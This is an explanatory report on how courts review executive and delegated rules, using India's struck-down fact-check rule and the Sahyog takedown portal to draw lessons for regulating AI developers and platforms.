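# Regulating AI by executive rule: how such rules fare in court and what that means for frontier AI oversight

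## How executive rules get their legal force and how courts test them

Ministers, agencies and presidents routinely make binding law under powers that a legislature has given them. This is called executive rulemaking, and it produces most of the general public law in the United Kingdom, according to the Hansard Society's guide *Delegated Legislation*. In recent years governments have used it to place duties on companies that develop AI models or run online platforms, usually under statutes that legislators wrote for other purposes. Courts have blocked some of these measures and let others stand, and governments have withdrawn a few before a court could rule.

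Many of the duties fall on *intermediaries*, services such as social media platforms that carry their users' content. An intermediary usually has a *safe harbour*, a statutory protection from liability for what users post. The protection tends to come with conditions, such as removing unlawful material once the platform learns of it, so a ministry that writes the conditions has considerable leverage over the platform. Other duties fall on the developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The models that meet this definition change as the technology advances, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating such models, treats deciding which ones to cover as particularly hard.

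### The order of legal instruments

Each legal instrument gets its force from one above it and yields to it when the two conflict. Guidance and voluntary commitments rank lowest because they are not binding on their own.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | A founding assembly, or the legislature by a special procedure | Every branch of government | Whoever holds the amending power |
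| Statute | The legislature | Everyone within its terms | The legislature; in the US and India also the courts, on constitutional grounds |
| Delegated rule | A minister, agency or president, under a statute | Everyone within its terms | The maker or a successor, by the required procedure; the legislature; the courts |
| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies; private parties only with a statute or the Constitution behind it | Any later president, at once; Congress, where it delegated the power; the courts |
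| Guidance or advisory | A ministry or agency | Nobody directly | The issuer, at any time |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's request | Nobody in law, unless a contract or statute adds force | Any company that walks away |

A *delegated rule* binds people as firmly as a statute does, provided it stays within its *parent statute*, the act that gives it legal force. Legislatures rarely enforce that limit. With very few exceptions, the British Parliament can accept or reject statutory instruments, the most common delegated rules there, but cannot amend them. The Hansard Society counted 16 rejections between 1950 and June 2022, with none by the House of Commons since 1979. In practice, this leaves much of the checking to the courts.

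An *executive order* is a US president's written direction to federal agencies. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, as Richards (2021) explained to Congress in *Executive Orders*. Each order must draw its legal authority from the president's own constitutional powers or from a delegation by Congress. A president can direct federal departments' own use of AI largely as head of the executive branch, but would normally need a statute to make a private developer hand over its test results.

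Officials use guidance, which Indian ministries often issue as an advisory, to explain how they read the law or what they would like companies to do. US courts often decline to review such documents because they do not bind the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). A company can ignore guidance without breaking the law, but it may hesitate to do so if the ministry that issued it also controls the company's safe harbour.

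### Why governments use delegated rules for AI

The standard reason for delegation is that a parliament has neither the time nor the capacity to write every technical requirement into an act, or to amend the act whenever the technology changes. Another reason is expertise. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), a paper that applies administrative law to AI, notes that Congress often creates an agency precisely because it does not understand what is happening in a field. Both reasons apply especially strongly to frontier models, since a definition that covers the leading systems this year may miss them next year.

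Some legislatures have not acted. Britain has no single AI statute and relies on existing law and regulators in areas such as data protection and product safety. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that a government spokesperson conceded in September 2026 that this might not always be enough. The same month, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, described the law as "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate it. Yet in December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, still argued that a domestic law would not simply make the risks go away, according to Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026).

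Meanwhile, the British government had tried a narrower route, proposing in October a new clause for a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament enacts such a clause, ministers will at least have a parent statute written with AI in mind, which American agencies mostly lack. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal limits of licensing AI models, finds that no US agency has specific and exclusive authority over AI capabilities. An American president who wants to act without Congress therefore has to find the power in an older statute, which leads to much of the litigation.

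### Four grounds for rejecting a rule

Courts review a rule only when someone challenges it. In the US, the challenger must show a concrete injury that the rule causes and that a court can remedy. Companies that must comply with a rule usually pass this test, but members of the public who merely think the rule is too weak often fail it.

Suppose a country's Online Services Act protects platforms from liability for users' posts, on any conditions the ministry of communications sets. The act also lets the ministry make rules "to carry out the purposes of this Act". The ministry then announces that a platform will keep this protection only if it gets a licence for every new chatbot before launch.

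The platforms' lawyers would begin with the parent statute. A rule that exceeds the power the statute grants is *ultra vires* and therefore invalid. The Supreme Court of India (2024) set out three steps for deciding this: identify the source of the power, interpret the rule, then decide whether the rule is consistent with the power and within its scope. Here the statute grants a power to set conditions on a safe harbour, and the rule in effect bars platforms from launching a chatbot without permission. The rule fits that power badly because the safe harbour concerns what users post, whereas a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model.

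The ministry has two replies. It can say that the rule compels nothing, since a platform may launch without a licence if it gives up its immunity. For a large platform this is hardly a choice, because it would face liability for every post on the site. The ministry's better reply is to rely on the catch-all clause about the purposes of the act. Such clauses are common, and the Supreme Court of India described the usual pattern as a broad grant of power followed by a list of specific subjects that does not narrow it. But a court would still have to find that licensing products is among the act's purposes, and the ministry would probably lose.

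An agency could not count on a US court to defer to its reading of a statute. From 1984, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide the best reading themselves, though they may give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive. Under the *major questions doctrine*, they also require clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance.

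Challengers can instead argue that the parent statute violates *nondelegation*, the constitutional limit on how much lawmaking power a legislature may hand over. If the argument succeeds, the court strikes down the grant of power, and the rules that depend on it fall too. In the US it almost never succeeds, because Congress need only supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy for the agency to pursue and boundaries on its authority. The Supreme Court has struck down a statute on nondelegation grounds only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review* comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025).

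The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how a statute can delegate power over a fast-moving technology. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect from telecommunications carriers whatever was "sufficient" to subsidise service for groups such as poor and rural customers, with no numerical cap. The challengers called this an unlimited power to tax. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, and that the Commission may subsidise only services that are essential, affordable and widely used. Because those criteria stayed fixed, the Commission could update the list of services as technology advanced. The justices also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates power over the whole national economy than when it delegates a narrow technical power. A commentator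 in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* concluded that the Court is losing interest in stricter limits on delegation, probably because the end of judicial deference to agencies and the major questions doctrine already address the same concern.

Other legal systems limit delegation differently. British courts cannot annul an act of Parliament for delegating too much power, and an act may contain a "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers amend acts by delegated rule. EU law reserves the essential elements of a measure to the legislature. In India, the president once referred the question of delegation to the Supreme Court after an earlier judgment cast doubt on laws that delegated legislative power.

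The hypothetical Online Services Act is somewhat vulnerable on this point because its clause on conditions contains no policy or limit, so a court would have to look for both in the rest of the act. A drafter could fix the clause by adding that conditions must help platforms remove unlawful content promptly. But this would also narrow the power, making the chatbot licence even harder to defend as *intra vires* (within the power granted by the act).

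Even a clear and well-bounded power does not justify a rule that breaches a constitutional right. Requiring a licence before launch resembles requiring a permit to publish, so the platforms would invoke freedom of expression and, in some countries, the right to carry on a business. The ministry would answer that a chatbot is a product and that governments routinely license products for safety. Courts would be far more likely to uphold a licence with published safety criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal than one that an official may refuse for any reason. Judges might also ask whether notifying the ministry or testing after launch would have been enough. Where the constitution also binds the legislature, re-enacting the licence requirement as a statute would not make it constitutional.

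Courts also test how the ministry made the rule. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs most challenges to US federal agencies, generally requires an agency to publish a proposal and take public comments, and courts expect it to answer the significant ones. The APA separately lets courts strike down "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, so an agency can lose because it ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. British courts check whether ministers followed the steps Parliament laid down and treated people fairly, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *What is secondary legislation and why do we have it*.

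If the ministry had a duty to consult, publishing its licence rule on a Friday and enforcing it from the Monday would be enough for a court to strike the rule down. Challengers could also plausibly argue that the rule was arbitrary if officials never explained why a bakery's ordering assistant needs the same licence as a frontier model. But a procedural defeat is the easiest to recover from, since the ministry can consult properly and reissue the same rule.

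Litigants usually challenge a rule on several grounds at once. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which cover skilled foreign workers, because Congress had not delegated the power to impose what amounted to a tax and because the government had skipped public comment. Another federal court had earlier upheld the same fee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

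### What a court can order

The usual remedy is to quash the rule, which American lawyers call *vacatur*. The rule then loses its legal effect for everyone, including people who never sued. An injunction instead orders particular parties to do something or to stop. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the US Supreme Court held that injunctions for the benefit of non-parties probably exceed the courts' power. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) concludes that the decision casts doubt on vacatur but does not settle whether courts can still use it. At least one lower court has since held that it may still vacate a rule for everyone, according to JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*. If courts lose that power, a developer that defeats an AI rule may free only itself, and its rivals will have to comply or bring their own suits.

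Instead of striking down a defective rule, courts sometimes send it back to the agency for repair and leave it in force meanwhile. They may also read a rule narrowly to uphold it. For instance, a judge could hold that the chatbot licence covers only chatbots that post among users' own content, where the link to the safe harbour is closer.

A *stay* suspends a rule temporarily, often until the case ends. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court stayed a federal air pollution rule because the agency had probably not adequately answered a public comment. For AI rules, a stay may matter as much as the final judgment, since a developer can release several generations of models while a case is pending.

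### Legal and political fragility

*Legal fragility* is the risk that a court will annul a rule, and it can persist as the rule ages. The default deadline for suing a US agency is six years, but the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024) that this period starts when the rule injures the challenger. A company founded after the agency issued the rule can therefore challenge it many years later, and AI has many new companies.

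*Political fragility* is the risk that the next executive will revoke the rule, which requires neither a lawsuit nor a legal defect. Executive orders are the most vulnerable to it. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they did not have to join a union. According to Richards, Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush undid that revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's action in 2009.

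A measure that is hard to challenge in court may still be easy to undo, and vice versa. Hardly anyone can sue over a voluntary commitment, but a company can abandon it quickly. A delegated rule with a doubtful basis in its parent statute may be easy to attack in court but laborious to repeal, because a US agency must generally repeal a final rule by the same procedure it used to make it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. A new administration can halt an unfinished rule as soon as it takes office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions*, so a rule left in draft by an outgoing government has almost no protection.

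Even final rules can be repealed quickly or left unenforced. An agency may skip public comment for "good cause", and in a 2025 memorandum the president told agencies that recent Supreme Court rulings gave them grounds to repeal certain rules immediately, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. Many such shortcuts take effect before a court can examine them, and a later defeat in court may not reverse the consequences, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). Under the Congressional Review Act, a simple majority in each chamber, with the president's signature, can for a limited period void a rule and bar the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form, as the American Action Forum explains. A government can also keep a rule but decline to enforce it, and US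 courts usually will not review that decision.

A change of government can also decide a pending lawsuit. If an agency withdraws a rule during a challenge, the court will often dismiss the case as moot without deciding whether the rule was lawful. Or the new government can stop defending the rule, as the Trump administration did with the Biden administration's efficiency rules for gas appliances. It told the Supreme Court that the rules rested on a legal error and that it was considering replacements. The energy companies in the case did not object, and the justices threw out the appeals court's ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules*.

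## India's fact-check rule, struck down in 2024

India's government defended its fact-check rule at every stage of the litigation, so the courts had to decide whether it was lawful. As a new condition of safe harbour, the rule required online platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host anything that a government unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading" about the central government's own business. The comedian Kunal Kamra challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court four days after the ministry published it, and the court struck it down in September 2024 in *Kunal Kamra v. Union of India*. Two of the three judges who considered the case found that the ministry had exceeded its statutory power and breached several constitutional rights.

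### How the condition worked

Gautam Patel, one of the two judges who first heard the case, explained in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected Matters* (2024) how the rule depended on its parent statute, the Information Technology Act 2000. Section 79(1) of the act protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post. Under section 79(2), an intermediary keeps this protection only if it observes due diligence and follows "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe". Section 87 lets the government make rules to carry out the act, including rules on those guidelines.

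The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued general rules for online intermediaries in 2021. They list material that platforms must try to keep off their services, such as pornography and content that infringes copyright. The list already covered false information communicated "knowingly and intentionally". On 6 April 2023 the ministry added any information about the central government's business that a government fact-check unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. Under Rule 7, a platform that failed to observe the rules would lose its safe harbour and face punishment under any applicable laws.

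If a newspaper posted an estimate of unemployment well above the official figure, the unit could label the post misleading without hearing from the newspaper or giving reasons. The platform would then have to remove the post or risk losing its immunity, and Rule 7 did not limit that risk to the flagged post. Most platforms would remove the post. The newspaper could still print the same estimate, because the rule applied only online.

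Kamra sued alongside the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines, whose members publish on social media, but no platform did. *Editors Guild of India Versus Union of India & Ors* (2024), an interim order by the Supreme Court of India, records the petitioners' argument that an intermediary guided by commercial interest would take flagged content down. If only regulated companies had been able to sue, the rule might never have been challenged in court.

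Solicitor General Tushar Mehta presented the rule as a modest response to the serious problem of deepfakes and false reports spreading widely. He argued that the platforms themselves had asked the government to step in, and that the government knew its own business best. His best argument was that a platform ignoring the fact-check unit would lose an immunity but would not automatically lose a lawsuit. If someone sued over a flagged post, the platform could still defend it as true, and a court would decide.

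This describes the law correctly but leaves out the platform's incentives. A company that hosts millions of posts has little reason to pay for a trial over one user's joke about a minister. Verfassungsblog (2024) described the fact-check unit as the last arbiter of what people could say online in India about the central government. Although a court would formally have had the last word, in practice most disputes would have ended when the platform deleted the post.

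### How Shreya Singhal had narrowed the statute

Article 19(1)(a) of India's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, and Article 19(2) allows the state to restrict it on only eight grounds: India's sovereignty and integrity, state security, good relations with other countries, public order, decency and morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to crime. Falsehood and the public interest are not among them.

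The Supreme Court applied that list to the Information Technology Act in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). It struck down section 66A, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online. It upheld section 79 but *read it down*, meaning it interpreted the section narrowly enough to keep it constitutional. Under section 79(3)(b), a platform loses safe harbour if it fails to remove material after learning, or being told by the government, that the material is being used to commit an unlawful act. The Court limited this removal duty to material that falls under Article 19(2).

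Kamra also cited the judgment to argue that takedown demands should come through a court order, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*. In his view, a fact-check unit that dealt directly with platforms would bypass the courts and make the government both judge and prosecutor. This part of his argument was weaker, since the 2021 rules also recognise takedown notices from authorised government agencies.

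The 2015 reading bound the ministry because a delegated rule takes its force from the statute as the courts interpret it. Once the Supreme Court had held that section 79 could penalise a platform only for hosting content within the eight categories, a minister could not add a ninth category by notification. However, the Court had narrowed section 79(3)(b), and the ministry relied on the separate power to issue guidelines under section 79(2), which the government could say *Shreya Singhal* did not affect. But then a ministry could escape the limits on takedown demands by calling the demands guidelines, and any restriction on speech has to satisfy Article 19(2) whichever clause it comes from. Both Bombay judges accepted that Article 19(2) limited the rule, but they disagreed about whether the rule stayed within that limit.

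### The split verdict of January 2024

Indian courts presume that a delegated rule is valid unless the challenger proves otherwise. The Supreme Court listed the grounds for striking one down in *State of Tamil Nadu v. P. Krishnamurthy* (2006). A rule fails if its maker lacked the competence to make it, if it exceeds or contradicts its parent statute, or if it conflicts with another statute. It also fails if it breaches a fundamental right or another part of the constitution, or if it is manifestly arbitrary.

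On 31 January 2024 Patel held the rule invalid and Justice Neela Gokhale held it valid. The parties agreed that the two judges had differed on every aspect of the case. Much of their disagreement was about how to read a single sentence. Gokhale thought that the words "knowingly and intentionally" in the older part of the clause also governed the new part, so the rule would reach only deliberate falsehoods. Patel thought that the word "or" separated the two parts. Otherwise the amendment would have been redundant, since the old clause already covered deliberate falsehoods on any subject, including the government. The government had weakened its position on this point by quoting, in its written submissions, a definition of "fake" that included content people spread unintentionally.

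#### The ultra vires reasoning

Patel dealt with the parent statute in six paragraphs of a 148-page judgment. He followed the steps that the Supreme Court would also use in its 2024 test for delegated rules, starting with the source of the power. The ministry had cited two items from the list in section 87, the guidelines for intermediaries and the procedure for blocking content under section 69A. Section 69A lets the government order platforms to block material on grounds such as national security and public order. Patel held that the fact-check rule could not be a blocking procedure, which left only the guidelines.

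He then gave two reasons why the rule went beyond a guideline. The first was that a fact-check unit has no particular connection with intermediaries, because it checks facts wherever they appear. The second was that the rule created substantive law that was not in the act, by imposing a duty to delete content on the government's word without section 69A's safeguards of written reasons and a prescribed procedure.

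The first reason is rather weak, because Section 79(2) describes guidelines in open terms, and a guideline on due diligence could sensibly refer to another body's findings. The second is much stronger, because Parliament had decided how the government may order content off the internet and what safeguards apply, and the ministry was using a different section to get a similar result without those safeguards. Arvind Datar, who appeared for the broadcasters' association, made the related argument that detailed blocking rules had existed since 2009 and already occupied the field.

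Patel concluded, citing *Shreya Singhal*, that no rule-making power extends beyond Article 19(2). This ultra vires argument depends on the constitution because it works only if the rule restricts speech outside the eight categories in which Article 19(2) permits restrictions. That was also the main free speech issue.

#### The constitutional grounds

On free speech, Mehta had argued that citizens have a right to accurate information and that the state must protect it. Patel rejected this, holding that the constitution protects speech and contains no separate right to receive only what the government considers true. His example was the *Financial Times* or the *Economist* publishing statistics on India's performance that the government disputes. Such a report would fall under none of the eight categories, yet the unit could label it misleading. A false post that called for a riot might fall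 under public order, but the rule was not limited to such cases. The government could still rebut any claim, as its Press Information Bureau already did.

The vagueness ground was that the ministry had not defined "fake", "false" or "misleading", or said what counted as the government's business. Mehta said that a set of 1961 rules on how ministries divide their work made clear what the government's business was. But the bureau's existing corrections, which the government offered as examples, covered police matters, medicine, elections and a statement attributed to a Chief Justice. In the same submissions, the government claimed both that the three adjectives were mathematically precise and that, like an elephant, they were impossible to describe but easy to recognise.

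Patel's equality reasoning, under Article 14, focused more on who benefited from the rule. It gave the central government a protection against falsehood that no state government or public bank had, and he found no reason for the difference. He said the government deserves no more protection from deepfakes than film actors or cricket stars do. The government would also judge its own case, without having to hear the user or disclose its evidence. He added that treating print and online publication differently infringed the right to carry on a profession under Article 19(1)(g).

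Proportionality received the least attention. Under the Supreme Court's five-part test, from *Gujarat Mazdoor Sabha* (2020), a measure must pursue a legitimate aim, be rationally connected to it, be necessary and go no further than needed, protect a legitimate purpose, and include sufficient safeguards against abuse. Datar argued mainly that the rule lacked safeguards. Patel agreed and held, in a single sentence, that it failed all five parts. That is hard to reconcile with his own view that digital fakes are a serious problem, since reducing them is presumably a legitimate aim. His finding on necessity has better support elsewhere in the judgment, where he notes that the Press Information Bureau could publish corrections without the power to have posts removed.

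#### Justice Gokhale's reasons for upholding the rule

The third judge later summarised Gokhale's reasons in the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra Versus Union of India* (2024). Gokhale held that the rule carried out sections 69A and 79 and was therefore within the act. She reasoned that, under *Shreya Singhal*, a platform could lose safe harbour only for content covered by Article 19(2). "Reasonable efforts" did not have to mean removal, because a platform could attach a disclaimer instead. The words "fake", "false" and "misleading" had their ordinary meanings. Users and platforms could complain through the existing grievance procedure and then go to court, and nobody could assume that officials would be biased merely because the government had appointed them.

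She also considered the challenge premature, because the petitioners feared abuses that had not happened. But she accepted that their fears were justified, and noted that the unit's charter and methods were unknown.

In effect, Gokhale upheld a milder rule than the one the ministry had published. The Supreme Court of India later identified four safeguards in her judgment: a disclaimer would be enough, the rule would apply only to knowing or reckless falsehoods, it would stay within Article 19(2), and any blocking would follow the 2009 procedure. The Court noted that these safeguards came from Mehta's submissions in court, and it recorded the petitioners' complaint that none of them appears in the rule.

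Patel's interpretation seems the better one, although courts prefer a reading that saves a rule to one that destroys it, which favours Gokhale's approach. The rule directed platforms not to host flagged content, and a post with a disclaimer is still on the platform. Gokhale's safeguards would also have left the fact-check unit with little to do that the government could not already do under existing law.

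### The stay and the deciding vote

The rule could not operate until the ministry designated a fact-check unit. In April 2023 the government promised the court that it would not do so until July, and it extended the promise eleven times. After the split verdict the case went to a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar. According to Supreme Court Observer, on 11 March 2024 he declined to keep the promise in force while he considered the case, because he thought designating the unit would not create an irreversible situation.

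Nine days later the government designated the Press Information Bureau's fact-check unit under the rule. A general election was approaching, and the petitioners argued that voters needed a free flow of information. On 21 March, one day after the designation, the Supreme Court of India stayed it until the High Court had decided the case. The Supreme Court expressed no view on who was right. It granted the stay because the challenge raised serious constitutional questions about free speech and because the government's promise had kept the unit out of operation for almost a year.

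Chandurkar gave his opinion on 20 September 2024. Under the court's procedure, he could decide only the points on which the first two judges had disagreed. Gokhale had not addressed whether the central government formed a legitimate class of its own, or the lack of hearings and reasoned decisions, so Patel's findings on those matters stood without further review.

The third judge sided with Patel on everything else. He held that the rule restricted speech on grounds outside Article 19(2), used vague and overbroad key terms, failed the proportionality test, and had a chilling effect on intermediaries. He also held that the court could not save the rule by interpreting it narrowly or by relying on the government's concessions about how it would use the rule. This last holding matters for anyone who drafts a broad rule and expects to reassure a court later. Mehta had said repeatedly that the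 unit would leave satire and opinion alone, but the rule itself contained no such exception.

Chandurkar gave the ultra vires issue one numbered paragraph. According to Nishith Desai Associates' *Bombay High Court brings Fact Check Unit saga to a close* (2024), he agreed that the rule created substantive law beyond what sections 69A and 79 allow. The law firm says he also found that the ministry had not laid the amendment before both houses of Parliament, as section 87(3) requires. Datar had argued this, but Patel did not rely on it in his ultra vires reasoning. The defect would be easy to repair because it is procedural.

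The Bombay High Court then issued its formal judgment on 26 September, in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (2024). Patel had retired, so Justice A.S. Gadkari sat in his place beside Gokhale. Gokhale had voted to uphold the rule, but she signed the order striking it down because the majority opinion bound the court.

| Date | Event | Time since notification |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2023 | Ministry notifies the rule | – |
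| 31 January 2024 | Two judges split | Nearly 10 months |
| 11 March 2024 | Third judge refuses interim relief | 11 months |
| 21 March 2024 | Supreme Court stays the fact-check unit | 11½ months |
| 20 September 2024 | Third judge finds the rule invalid | 17½ months |
| 26 September 2024 | High Court strikes the rule down | Nearly 18 months |
| March 2026 | Supreme Court takes up the government's appeal and refuses a stay | About 35 months |

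Eighteen months is a long time for platforms to work under an unlawful rule, but the delay did limited damage because the government's promise and then the stay kept the unit from using its new power. Without them, platforms could have deleted flagged posts throughout the election campaign, and the September judgment would have come only after the vote.

### Whether the ultra vires ground would have sufficed

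Formally, the rule could have been struck down on statutory grounds alone. A rule that exceeds its parent statute is invalid even if it infringes nobody's rights, and Chandurkar listed the excess of statutory power as a separate conclusion. But the final order relied on the constitution, declaring the amendment "unconstitutional" without mentioning the statute in the same sentence.

The ultra vires argument is less secure than it looks because it depends on what the rule required. If platforms had to delete flagged posts, the ministry had created a new takedown power, which section 79 does not obviously grant. If they could keep a post up with a disclaimer, the rule would look much more like an ordinary due diligence guideline, and Gokhale's conclusion that it was within the act would be easier to defend. A court considering only this argument would probably still have struck the rule down,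 since the text says "not host", but it would have had to explain the limits of section 79(2) far more fully than either judge in the majority did.

If the rule had failed only on statutory grounds, Parliament could have amended section 79 to authorise a fact-check unit, and the ministry could then have reissued the rule. The free-speech finding blocks this route because Article 19(2) binds Parliament as well as ministers. Patel agreed with Datar that adding to the article's eight categories of permitted restrictions would take a constitutional amendment. The other constitutional defects are easier to fix. A new rule could define its terms, give users a hearing and let an independent body make the decisions, but it would still have to stay within the eight categories.

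An AI safety rule that did not restrict what people may publish would be harder to challenge on free-speech grounds. If the ministry used section 79 to make developers report the results of their safety tests, for example, the case would depend largely on the statute. The ministry would then face the same difficulty as with the hypothetical chatbot licence, because section 79's safe harbour concerns users' content.

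### The appeal to the Supreme Court

The government appealed. In March 2026 the Supreme Court formally asked the other side to respond and sent the case to a three-judge bench. It refused to stay the High Court's judgment, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*, so the ministry cannot enforce the rule in the meantime. Mehta told the court that the government did not intend to suppress humour, satire or criticism. Datar replied that "misleading" still had no clear definition and that section 69A already let the government block content. Supreme Court Observer's history of the case, last updated on 10 March 2026, lists the challenge as pending.

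Chief Justice Surya Kant said that online misinformation could be dangerous and affect public institutions, but that any regulatory framework would need clearly defined safeguards. The bench also said it would lay down principles for curbing misinformation, so besides upholding or reversing the High Court's decision, it may describe a kind of fact-checking rule that it would accept.

The court's grounds will determine what the ministry can do next. If the court rejects the rule only for vagueness and missing safeguards, the ministry can publish a better draft under the same act. If it holds that section 79(2) cannot support a fact-check unit, the government will need new legislation. That holding could also affect the ministry's 2026 rules on AI-generated content, which add conditions to the same safe harbour, and perhaps Kamra's separate petition against the government's takedown portal.

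The states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu set up their own fact-check units while the Bombay case was pending, according to Nishith Desai Associates. The High Court struck down only the central government's rule, so anyone who objects to a state unit may have to bring a new case.

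## India's takedown portal and its 2026 rules on AI-generated content

India's government lost the fact-check case but has another way to get posts removed under the same safe harbour provision, section 79 of the Information Technology Act. Ministries and police forces send takedown notices to platforms through Sahyog, a government portal in use since late 2024. X Corp, which owns the social media platform X, challenged the portal, and the Karnataka High Court dismissed its case in September 2025. In February 2026 the IT ministry added duties on AI-generated content to the 2021 rules for online intermediaries. The portal and the new duties both depend on section 79, and the Supreme Court has yet to decide how much that section authorises.

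### X Corp's case against the Sahyog portal

Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground* describes the portal as only a channel for notices. A notice gets its legal force from section 79(3)(b), which withdraws safe harbour from a platform that leaves unlawful material up after the government notifies it. Rule 3(1)(d) of the 2021 rules sets the deadline for removal.

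X sued after the Ministry of Railways ordered it to take down posts about a stampede at New Delhi railway station, according to Newslaundry's *HC dismisses X plea challenging govt portal over takedown orders* (2025). The company argued that section 79 only describes when a platform is immune from liability and gives officials no power to order anything. If the ministry wanted the posts blocked, it had to use section 69A and follow the safeguards in the blocking rules of 2009. The two routes differ considerably:

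| | Section 69A order | Section 79(3)(b) notice |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A list that includes national security and public order | Any unlawful act, within the limits of Article 19(2) |
| Review before removal | A committee examines the request, except in emergencies | None by a committee |
| Notice to those affected | Officials must try to identify and notify the user or the platform | Officials notify only the platform |
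| If the platform refuses | Criminal penalties | Loss of safe harbour |

According to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, the government defended the portal as a tool for coordinating action against unlawful content. A better argument for the government is that a platform commits no offence by ignoring a section 79 notice, as the last row of the table shows. But as with the fact-check rule, few platforms will risk their immunity for one user's post.

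Justice M. Nagaprasanna ruled against X on 24 September 2025. He held that the portal is a facilitation mechanism and not an instrument of censorship, according to the legal publisher SCC Online, and that Rule 3(1)(d) is neither ultra vires nor arbitrary. *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil* (Bose, 2025) reported that he also refused to apply American free speech law and warned against relying too heavily on *Shreya Singhal*. That case had dealt with rules from 2011, and he thought the 2021 rules needed a fresh interpretation. He also held that X could not invoke Article 19, because the article protects citizens and X is a foreign company.

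The citizenship point is a serious obstacle to X's free speech claim, but it does not answer the ultra vires argument, because a foreign company can still argue that a rule exceeds its parent statute. The judge's treatment of *Shreya Singhal* is less convincing. In that case the Supreme Court interpreted section 79 itself as well as the 2011 rules, and Parliament has not rewritten the section since, so the 2015 reading still binds the ministry. *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*, a column in The Leaflet, accuses the 351-page judgment of "paying lip service to Article 19's limits".

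Still, X has a harder case than Kunal Kamra had against the fact-check unit. Section 79 doesn't mention fact-checking, but section 79(3)(b) expressly mentions notice from "the appropriate Government or its agency". Parliament evidently expected officials to send notices. It is much less clear that Parliament expected them to avoid section 69A's safeguards by sending notices about material that section already covers. Justice Patel objected to the fact-check rule partly for this reason. If the Supreme Court agrees with him, it could limit notices to subjects outside section 69A, such as defamation, without closing the portal.

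#### How officials use the power

Early use of the portal seems to have been modest. The exam-coaching site Drishti IAS reports 130 notices between October 2024 and April 2025, with 65 intermediaries connected. Removals have since grown quickly, although not all of them come from the portal. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) reports that Meta restricted over 41,000 items in India in the second half of 2025, nearly triple the number a year earlier.

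A month after the Karnataka judgment, the ministry (MeitY) amended Rule 3(1)(d). In *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021*, it said the changes were meant to improve transparency and accountability. Notices must now give reasons, and a police notice must come from an officer of at least deputy inspector general rank. It is unclear how well the police follow the rank requirement. The freelance journalist Sachin Gupta told Newslaundry in 2026 that inspectors, who are several ranks lower, had sent X two notices about his posts, and that senior officers in both districts knew nothing about them. One of the posts showed pilgrims blocking a highway.

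The amendment makes individual notices easier to defend, but X's main objection remains. The ministry chose to require reasons and a senior signature and can remove those safeguards, whereas Parliament itself required a procedure with safeguards in section 69A. The government has also continued to expand its use of this power, and in May 2026 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) published its own notification under section 79(3)(b) for sending notices to intermediaries.

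### The Supreme Court's stays

X and DigiPub News India Foundation, which represents digital news publishers, appealed to a larger bench of the Karnataka High Court. In Bombay, Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani had filed separate challenges to the portal. The government asked the Supreme Court to take over all four cases. On 22 July 2026 the Court stayed them while it considers the request, and set 10 August as the date for responses, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*.

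This stay pauses the lawsuits but not the portal. Delay did users little harm in the fact-check case because the disputed unit was idle, but here officials can keep sending notices while the cases are on hold. The only judgment on the portal is in the government's favour.

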